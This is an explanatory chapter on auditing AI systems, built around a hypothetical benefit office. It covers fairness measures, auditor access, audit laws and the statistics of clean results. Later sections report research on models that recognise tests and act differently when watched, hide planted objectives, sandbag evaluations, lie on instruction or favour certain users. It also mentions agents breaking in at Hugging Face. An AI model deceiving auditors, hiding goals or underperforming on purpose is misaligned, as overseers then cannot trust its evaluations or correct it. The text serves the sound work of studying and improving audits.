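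Which standard to use depends on whose interest matters most. A claimant with a sound claim cares about wrongful delays, the treasury cares about errors found, and a caseworker wants most of the flags to be right. Since a wrongful delay can leave someone unable to pay the rent, there is a good case for giving the most weight here to the share of sound claims that are flagged. But that is a policy judgement, which parliament or the manager should make before seeing the results. Otherwise someone can calculate all the measures and report the one the system passes. Gerchick and colleagues mention a version of this called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or models that give the best figures.

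The auditor should also ask where the 500 and the 200 come from. If caseworkers used to check group A's claims more thoroughly, they will have found more errors there, and the true rates may be closer together. Only a careful recheck of randomly chosen claims from both groups would show whether they are.

### When the standard depends on human judgement

Counting flags is easy once the office has chosen a measure. Checking whether the letters the system drafts are "demeaning" is harder, because someone has to decide which ones are demeaning.

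Einwiller and colleagues had this difficulty with "authoritarian". They divided it into three parts, taken from social science: support for harming people when authorities approve, submission to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. In a pilot, two of the researchers independently marked a selection of model responses for each part. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

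α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Theirs was between 0.23 and 0.37. The plain percentage of agreement can be high even when alpha is low. If two caseworkers each mark 10 of 100 letters as demeaning but have only 5 in common, they agree on 90 of the 100 letters, yet their alpha is only about 0.45.

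The researchers discussed the disputed responses, asked a third colleague to decide what they couldn't settle, rewrote the instructions, and raised the threshold for calling a response authoritarian. They did not use the pilot responses to evaluate their final method. The procedure is sensible, but it means they set part of the standard while measuring. With a lower threshold, they would probably have reported higher rates for the same models.

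They then trained a language model to do the marking on a large scale. It found only 58% of the responses that people had marked as authoritarian, but almost never marked one that people had not. Such errors are easy to correct for on average. If q is the share that the marking model reports, t the share of authoritarian responses it finds, and f the share of other responses it wrongly marks, then

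estimated true share = (q − f) / (t − f).

If it marks 2.9% of responses and f is close to zero, the estimate is 5%. "True" here means "as the annotators would have marked it", so the formula can't correct a bias that the annotators share. The researchers say their annotators had the same cultural background, so annotators from elsewhere might reach different conclusions about which models are the most worrying.

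The method of questioning also made a large difference. Einwiller and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questionnaires from psychology and 1,000 realistic requests, such as writing a policy statement. All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but even the worst expressed authoritarian views in only about 8% of its responses to the realistic requests. Across 14 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01. With so few models the true correlation could be quite different, but an auditor who used only the questionnaires would have had no good reason to think their ranking of the models applied to ordinary use. For the office, this means testing the letters it actually sends rather than asking the model whether claimants deserve respect.

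### Who does the work

The supplier's engineers know the system best and can fix the problems they find. But according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors include commercial firms, researchers, campaign groups and, in the EU, *notified bodies*, organisations that member states designate to check products against the law.

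An external auditor has a reason to be lenient if the supplier chooses it, pays it and can hire a milder one next year. The EU's Digital Services Act has rules against this. It requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, though. A public office could go further and let the national audit office choose the auditor.

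### What access, data and computing power contribute

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that auditors need data and computing power as well as access to the model, and they measured how far one of the three can replace another. The debate about how much an auditor should be allowed to see is mostly about access to the model.

They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe. It learned from examples with known answers, and they then tested it on new ones. They varied the following:

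- **Access:** the probe saw only the model's output, or also the numerical scores behind it, or also the internal values of one or more layers of the network.
- **Data:** the number of queries it could use.
- **Computing power:** the size of the probe, from 500 to 200,000 parameters in the largest range.

In one task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Raising the number of queries from 4 to as many as 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so seeing more outputs helps more than seeing how the model produced them.

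Another task was to detect manipulated evidence, where a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers. To make the substitution hard to notice, they chose inputs that were similar to the real one but received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

The probe's score is how often it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With access to only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers have lost. Beyond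 about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

For the remaining task, detecting lies, they used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to recognise the lies. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer by 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and that one layer, the probe scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, it scored 0.90, so the extra data nearly made up for the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and that one layer, it scored 0.98.

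The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as a model denying knowledge of something dangerous. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the probe had learned to detect the effects of being told to lie. Anyone who offers the office a lie detector should therefore have to say which lies it was developed on and show how well it works on others.

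The directions of these results are more convincing than their sizes. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from randomly generated data, so they differ greatly from a system that reads letters and payslips. The probe also learned from over a thousand models with known answers, whereas the office's auditor has one system and no known answer. The charts show the best of 64 runs at each setting, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. Some of the benefit of computing power may also come from the method, since the probe had to learn how to compare two groups, while an auditor could subtract one average from the other. Goyal and colleagues say that other methods might do better with the same resources, and that three tasks can't represent all audits.

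Their fairness gap also leaves out whether each prediction is right, because it compares only average predictions. To find out how many *sound* claims the system flags, the auditor needs experienced people to recheck them. At half an hour each (an invented figure), 1,000 claims would take 500 hours, and even full access to the model's weights wouldn't shorten that.

### Trade secrets, privacy and who may look

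Companies have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and personal data, and note that outsiders can do damage with ordinary queries alone. Researchers have used queries to work out hidden characteristics of models, extract text from their training data, train cheaper imitations and get around their safety restrictions. Someone who copied the weights could do all this without the company noticing.

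Auditors reply that a company can't expect others to believe a result they couldn't check. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which shows only inputs and outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. In a later exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only query access missed. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that private companies control much of the data and computing power that outside auditors need. If only the companies' own employees can do the audits, there is no real enforcement.

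One proposed compromise is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside expert who works inside the company with extensive access. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. The evaluator can examine things that no outsider would see, while the company keeps its confidential information in-house. But few organisations will get such a position, and those that do may hesitate to criticise a company that can end the arrangement. The company may also control what they publish. OpenAI, for example, could redact non-public information from an outside report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Independent outsiders can say what they like, and many of them can check the same system, but they usually have less access.

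The results on access suggest dividing the work according to the question. An outside statistician could measure whether the benefit system delays one group more than another without seeing the model's weights. She would need many claims, the right to publish, and a record of which group each claimant belongs to. The group records may be the hardest to get, because the office might not record claimants' origin, perhaps for good privacy reasons. A small team with access to the model's internals could handle the questions that can't be answered from outputs alone.

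An audit also needs precautions against manipulated evidence. Einwiller and colleagues point out that a provider could serve a well-behaved model to users who look like auditors and a different one to everyone else, though they saw no sign of this. The office's auditor could send test claims through a caseworker's normal account, mixed in with real ones, so that the supplier can't easily recognise them. A company can also use cryptographic methods, such as one that Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, to prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. That would show the auditor that nobody had swapped the answers, but not that the office uses the same model for its everyday work.

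### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can go wrong when a legislature requires audits. Since July 2023, the law has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have had each tool audited for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

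Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although news reports said that companies would have to prove their software wasn't racist or sexist. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, but other laws against discrimination would apply. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not disability or age.

Missing data can make even these figures misleading. Suppose the employer in the example had 50 more applicants who didn't give their sex, and 5 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that most published audits reported ratios consistent with the four-fifths rule, but that many of the tools could violate it once the missing data are considered.

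The audits were also hard to find. There was no public register, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. By early November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. The other companies may not have broken the law, because it doesn't cover all such software and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. Earlier researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

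The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. The law remains in effect, and in 2026 the city ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

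Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require employers to tell people when they use AI in these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The amendments, in effect since January 2026, don't require a bias audit. New York does, but it doesn't require the audit to show any particular result. A benefit office would be better off with both an audit requirement and a ban on discriminatory use.

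### Other laws and voluntary schemes

Two California laws on AI would not help someone who had lost a benefit. SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must publish safety information and report certain serious incidents, but they don't have to hire an independent auditor. SB 1119, approved on 10 September 2026, concerns children's use of companion chatbots. Goyal and colleagues count it among recent laws that require audits or related assessments.

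The EU's AI Act covers benefit systems. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and, before selling it, complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets suppliers of most such systems, including those that assess entitlement to benefits, do this assessment themselves. Assessment by outside organisations, called notified bodies, is mainly for biometric systems such as face recognition, although Verma and colleagues describe these bodies as evaluating high-risk systems for social welfare too. The EU has postponed the duties for systems like the benefit office's until December 2027, so the office can't count on the Act to provide an independent audit now, and perhaps not then either.

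The United States has no federal law that requires audits of advanced AI models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would set audit requirements for the companies that develop them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the bill would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework.

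The White House has a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it doesn't plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies will learn the details. The technology news site TNW reports that an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review had become a voluntary 30-day one. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the government to release the framework. If the standard is secret, nobody outside can tell what passing means. There is a reasonable case for keeping some test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding the standard itself.

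A company can also turn down a voluntary review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

As the customer, the benefit office has one advantage over these governments. It can refuse to buy the system unless the contract lets an auditor of its choice send test claims without warning, identify the exact version that produced each proposal, and publish the findings without the supplier's consent. It should ask for these terms before signing, because the supplier has much less reason to agree once the office depends on the system for 1,000 claims a day.

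## What a clean audit result shows and does not show

In a hypothetical audit, a statistician runs 3,000 claims through the benefit system, looks for refusals that cite a nonexistent rule, and finds none. These 3,000 clean tests don't establish that the system never invents rules, which is what the manager would like to announce.

### How often the fault could still occur

Suppose the system invents a rule on a share p of claims. Each test then comes out clean with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

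(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tests find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. A system that handles 1,000 claims a day could therefore still be refusing one person a day under a rule that parliament never passed.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, an audit like this would find at least one case at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. To calculate that chance, the statistician would have to say how likely she thought the different rates were before the audit.

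The rule comes from medicine, where people make the same mistake as the manager. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death may still have a death rate of 5%.

Rare faults usually escape a test of this size:

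| True rate of the fault | How often it would happen in the office | Chance that 3,000 tests all miss it | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Once a day | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every ten days | 74% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Every 100 days | 97% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | Every 1,000 days | 99.7% | 3 million |

At 1,000 claims a day, the office would need more than eight years to receive 3 million claims.

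A clean result is therefore good evidence about common faults and poor evidence about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result on 520 tests, the number in a widely used set of harmful requests, should change the view of someone undecided between two failure rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one. At 1% the tester would expect about five failures, so finding none would be surprising. Even one failure would favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1.

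If the two possible failure rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the clean result is almost equally likely under both, so it barely helps the tester distinguish them, while a single failure would be nearly twice as likely under the higher rate. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a clean run on it puts an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate. That may be low enough for rude replies but not for help with a chemical weapon.

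### What counts as one test

The 3,000 tests may be worth fewer than 3,000. Suppose the statistician wrote 120 basic claims and made 25 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the system handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other 24 correctly too, so they add less information than 24 new claims would. A standard correction is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

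where m is the number of versions of each claim and ρ measures how strongly their results go together. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 tests are worth about 880, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%, or three claims a day. Kaur treats this as an approximation. It also has an awkward feature, which is that a clean run can't reveal ρ. If nothing failed, the statistician can't see whether failures cluster, so she has to assume a value or take one from an earlier test that did find failures.

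Reports often leave out the figures a reader would need for these calculations. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 prompts, four of which produced a response that counted as harmful. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the rate users would care about. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of tests and the rounding rule. For example, twelve failures in 3,000 tests is a rate of 0.4%, which is 0% to the nearest whole percent.

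Running each claim once in an audit is enough to estimate the overall rate if the office also runs each claim once, but it doesn't show that the system handles a particular claim safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

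An automated judge marked these answers, and with so many samples, even rare errors by the judge could affect the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the 74.0% may still be false alarms.

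### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

No one will check 3 million benefit claims by hand. Some methods let auditors learn more from fewer tests, but each requires an assumption that random testing does not.

In a *targeted search*, testers write the claims most likely to cause the fault, then adjust them based on the results. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) automated this kind of search and compared it with less directed testing on four small models and eight unwanted behaviours. The targeted search produced more of the unwanted behaviour in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The less directed method could do as well, but only with many more samples.

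A search for failures gives engineers examples to study, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. If a tester writes 50 claims with contradictory tenancy agreements and the system invents a rule in five of them, this doesn't mean it invents rules in 10% of ordinary claims. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place.

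Kaur shows how to calculate how strong the evidence from such a search is. Suppose a team would find a certain fault 90% of the time if the system had it, and would report it in 10% of acceptable systems. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a faulty one (0.9 divided by 0.1). If the team would also report the fault in 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio falls to 1.5, although the team is just as good at finding real faults. To learn these percentages, the team has to practise on systems already known to be faulty or acceptable, and a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as one trial. Kaur says that AI companies often have suitable models but almost never report how well their testers did on them.

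Another approach uses near-failures, such as when a system handles a claim correctly but had a 1% chance of inventing a rule. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of failure for every test query, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers. They then use the trend among the riskiest queries to predict how high that chance would get in a larger set of queries. If the riskiest of n queries fails with probability 10⁻ᵏ, their method assumes that k shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold.

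For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 claims has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing (k = 4), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (k = 3). Each tenfold increase in the number of claims then multiplies k by ¾. For 10,000 claims, k would be 2.25, a chance of about 1 in 180, and for 100,000 claims it would be about 1.69, or 1 in 49. The statistician would expect the office to receive a claim with a 1 in 49 chance of failing about every hundred days, even if she had never seen the system fail.

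Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts by using between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry, but too rough for a guarantee. The method fits its trend to only ten queries and assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones. If parliament creates a new benefit in June, the trend from May's claims may no longer apply.

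Angell and colleagues make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. They alter a model's internal values so that it gives more harmful answers, and sample from this altered version. Each harmful answer counts as

probability under the real model / probability under the altered model.

A failure that the alteration made 100 times as likely therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would include such a failure only about 5% of the time. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the real one. If the real model sometimes invents rules about housing and the altered one mostly invents rules about savings, most runs will underestimate the probability of failure. Each estimate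 also applies to only one query, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### When most of the alarms are false

An audit can miss real faults, but it can also report faults that aren't there, and this happens often when violations are rare.

Suppose the office keeps 100,000 transcripts of the system's work, and 100 of them contain a real violation, such as an invented rule. Nobody can read them all, so an automated checker does. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags only 1% of the other transcripts (again, the numbers are invented). It then flags 90 real violations and 999 harmless transcripts, and

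share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

An auditor who reported all 1,089 flags as violations would overstate the number of violations about elevenfold. Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each would take a person about 180 hours and would still miss the 10 violations in transcripts the checker did not flag. For half the flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the harmless transcripts.

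The auditor can correct the total for the checker's average errors, as with the authoritarian responses, but this works badly when the behaviour is rare. If she assumes that the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts when it actually flags 0.9%, the corrected estimate is about minus 12 violations. She would need to know the false alarm rate far more precisely than anyone is likely to.

A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, both will flag 81 real violations and about 10 harmless transcripts, so 89% of the transcripts they both flag are real violations. However, counting only those transcripts misses 19 violations instead of 10. The gain is also smaller if both checkers make the same mistake on an odd sentence, as two language models may well do.

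An imperfect checker also weakens a clean result. If it catches only a share t of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(tn). A checker that catches 58%, like Einwiller and colleagues' marking model, would raise the limit for 3,000 clean tests from 0.1% to 0.17%. This assumes that it misses failures at random. A checker that has never seen the benefit regulations could accept every invented rule that sounds plausible, and its clean result would then be no evidence that the cited rules exist. A short ordinary program that looks up each cited rule in the list of rules in force would detect invented rules better than a language model.

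### Claims and versions that nobody tested

These limits apply to claims like the ones tested. If the statistician draws her 3,000 claims at random from those the office received in May, the result covers claims like May's, but if she writes them herself, it covers the kind of claims that statisticians write.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, prompts within a test set had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. This is expected because people wrote the test prompts to provoke harmful answers, while most users just want help with something. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare them with. A low failure rate on prompts like these places no mathematical limit on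 the failure rate in ordinary use, so any claim that the two are related needs a separate argument.

Even a random sample provides little information about small groups. If 40 in 1,000 claims include a handwritten payslip, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 120 of them. For these claims, the upper limit is 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit for all claims. An auditor worried about handwritten payslips should therefore test more of them than a random sample would include.

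The result also applies only to the version and instructions that the statistician tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit report state the model version, date, settings and tools, partly to guard against unannounced changes by the supplier. After such a change, she can reuse the same 3,000 claims only if the supplier hasn't trained the model on them in the meantime. If it has, a clean result is weak evidence of how the model handles other claims.

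### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, and this may affect how they behave. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a small group of people.

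Rates of test recognition reported in 2026 depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect several that Anthropic published. In about 9% of the transcripts from one test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model said it might be in a test. A method that translates internal values into words found signs of recognition in 26% of the problems in a programming test and 16% of the cases in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its tests mentioned being tested extremely rarely. It treats this rate as a lower limit on recognition, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

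*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. That was probably the right decision, because a clean result would have shown only how the model behaves when it has noticed that it is being tested.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, studied a model they had trained not to take hidden actions against its instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the model took more of these actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. So at least part of the measured improvement depended on recognising the test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition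 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well advanced models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has detected that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Because the effect can go in either direction, an auditor can't just add a few percentage points to the result as a safety margin.

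Running more tests does not help either if the auditor averages over all the cases. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a simple proof, which compares a system that behaves acceptably in every test but never in ordinary use with one that behaves acceptably half the time in both. If half the cases look like tests and half look like ordinary use, both systems score 50%. To tell them apart, the auditor has to report separate rates for cases that look like tests and cases that look like ordinary use. In an example with invented numbers, a system misbehaves in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, which is over the limit even though the system appeared to pass.

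This is a bigger problem for some audits than for others. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life. Such a task could look like a test to a model, however carefully the testers write it. The problem is smaller for the benefit office, because it can test the system on copies of old claims, which look like real ones. The statistician can also recheck a random sample of live decisions after the launch. Those decisions weren't tests when the system made them, so it couldn't have recognised them as tests.

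### Blind exercises with planted faults

Researchers have planted faults in models and had other people look for them, to test how well auditors can find a fault without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and these programs have flaws. The researchers taught their model about a long list of supposed flaws and trained it to exploit them, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The study shows that such an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

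In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used far more models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

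Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many text openings, which the audited model then continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internal values helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then falsely reported faults, which the agent investigated.

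The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, hardly any tool was better than plain chat. If the researchers had built only the easy models, they would have greatly overestimated their tools.

Some behaviours appeared only in particular circumstances. One kind of model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it used a tool that made the model write the *user's* messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A benefit system that treated one employer's former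 staff differently could similarly pass thousands of tests if none of the test claimants had worked for that employer.

Every AuditBench model had something to find, so the exercise doesn't measure false alarms. An agent that makes ten guesses about a model with nothing to find will be wrong all ten times. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three behaved oddly but performed as well as they could. A second team of three or four people, with 160 hours of work between them, had to classify each model. They caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

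With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, the second team got two of the five right, while random guessing would get two and a half right on average. The result comes from one team and a handful of models prepared by people who were trying to fool that team, so it is not an estimate of how audits usually go. But it shows that careful people with plenty of time can produce convincing evidence against a harmless model.

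### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal values, often in a way that researchers can read. A fault that develops gradually in ordinary training, such as a slight harshness towards people with irregular incomes, may be more spread out. The auditors in these exercises also know, or strongly suspect, that there is a fault to find.

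In another way, planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones. The researchers trained their models not to disclose the faults, and the first team in Taylor and colleagues' study worked hard to deceive the second. If the benefit system has learned to respond to typed cover letters, nobody has trained it to hide this, and a simple comparison of claims with and without the letter would reveal it.

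Success on planted faults is therefore good evidence that a method can find faults *of that kind*. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that her system has a hidden fault like those in AuditBench (an invented figure), and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would have detected such a fault 58% of the time and never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5%.

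If the audit would have detected the fault only 22.2% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the fault is present to about 16%, which is hardly a change. For faults unlike the planted ones, nobody knows what detection rate to use in the formula.

The office could run a small exercise of its own before the audit. An engineer makes ten copies of the system and plants a different fault in each of five, such as a bias against one district or a tendency to ignore the second page of a letter. The auditors examine all ten without knowing which ones he altered. If they find all five faults, the zero-failure calculation can be applied in reverse to show, with 95% confidence, that they would find at least 55% of such faults, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Most audits don't come with even this modest guarantee.

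### How to word the conclusion

An audit report should claim no more than its evidence supports. For the invented rules, the wording could depend on the evidence as follows (the numbers are made up):

| What the auditors have | What they can write |
|---|---|
| Failures that a person has confirmed | "Version 3 cited a non-existent rule in the four claims listed in the annex." |
| A targeted search that found nothing | "Two testers searched for this fault for 80 hours and did not find it. In a blind exercise beforehand, they found four of five planted faults and accused one of five unaltered systems." |
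| A clean random sample | "We drew 3,000 claims at random from those received in May and ran each once through version 3, with the office's instructions of 1 May. A program compared every cited rule with the rules in force and found no mismatch. For claims like these, the rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence." |
| Evidence that tests and ordinary use differ | "The rate was below 0.1% in our tests. The system behaved differently on live claims, so this limit does not apply to ordinary use." |
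| No suitable tests | "We could not assess claims for the new housing benefit, because the office had received only six." |

"Found in these cases" is the safest of these statements. It remains true even if the sample was unrepresentative, the tests were unlike real use or the supplier has since changed the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar point about claims that a system *can* do something. Statements about how often something happens need more support. A statement that the rate in use is below some limit can be false if the system behaves better in tests than in use.

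The result from the clean random sample has the longest wording because each condition in it could fail to hold. If an editor shortens it to "the system does not cite non-existent rules", a reader can no longer tell that the result covers only May's claims, or that the system could still have refused one claim a day by citing a non-existent rule.

"Absent" isn't on the list because no number of clean tests can justify it. The limit 3/n gets smaller as n grows but never reaches zero, and it applies only to the kinds of claim that were in the sample. To show that the model never invents a rule, someone would have to try every possible claim, which is impossible in practice, or prove it from the weights, which nobody can currently do for a large language model.

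As with the code that limits the system to three outputs, the office can get a proof about a short program placed after the model. The program that looks up each cited rule could hold back any letter that cites a rule not on the list. The auditors could then write that no such letter can leave the office through this program, but they still couldn't rule out letters that cite a real rule and apply it to the wrong person.

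## Putting a person in a position to catch wrong outputs

Even after a good audit, the benefit system will get some claims wrong, and the office relies on its caseworkers to catch these errors before anyone loses money. Catching them is part of *human oversight*, in which people set limits for a system in use, monitor it, and can override or stop it. Caseworkers can catch errors only if the office gives them what they need to do so.

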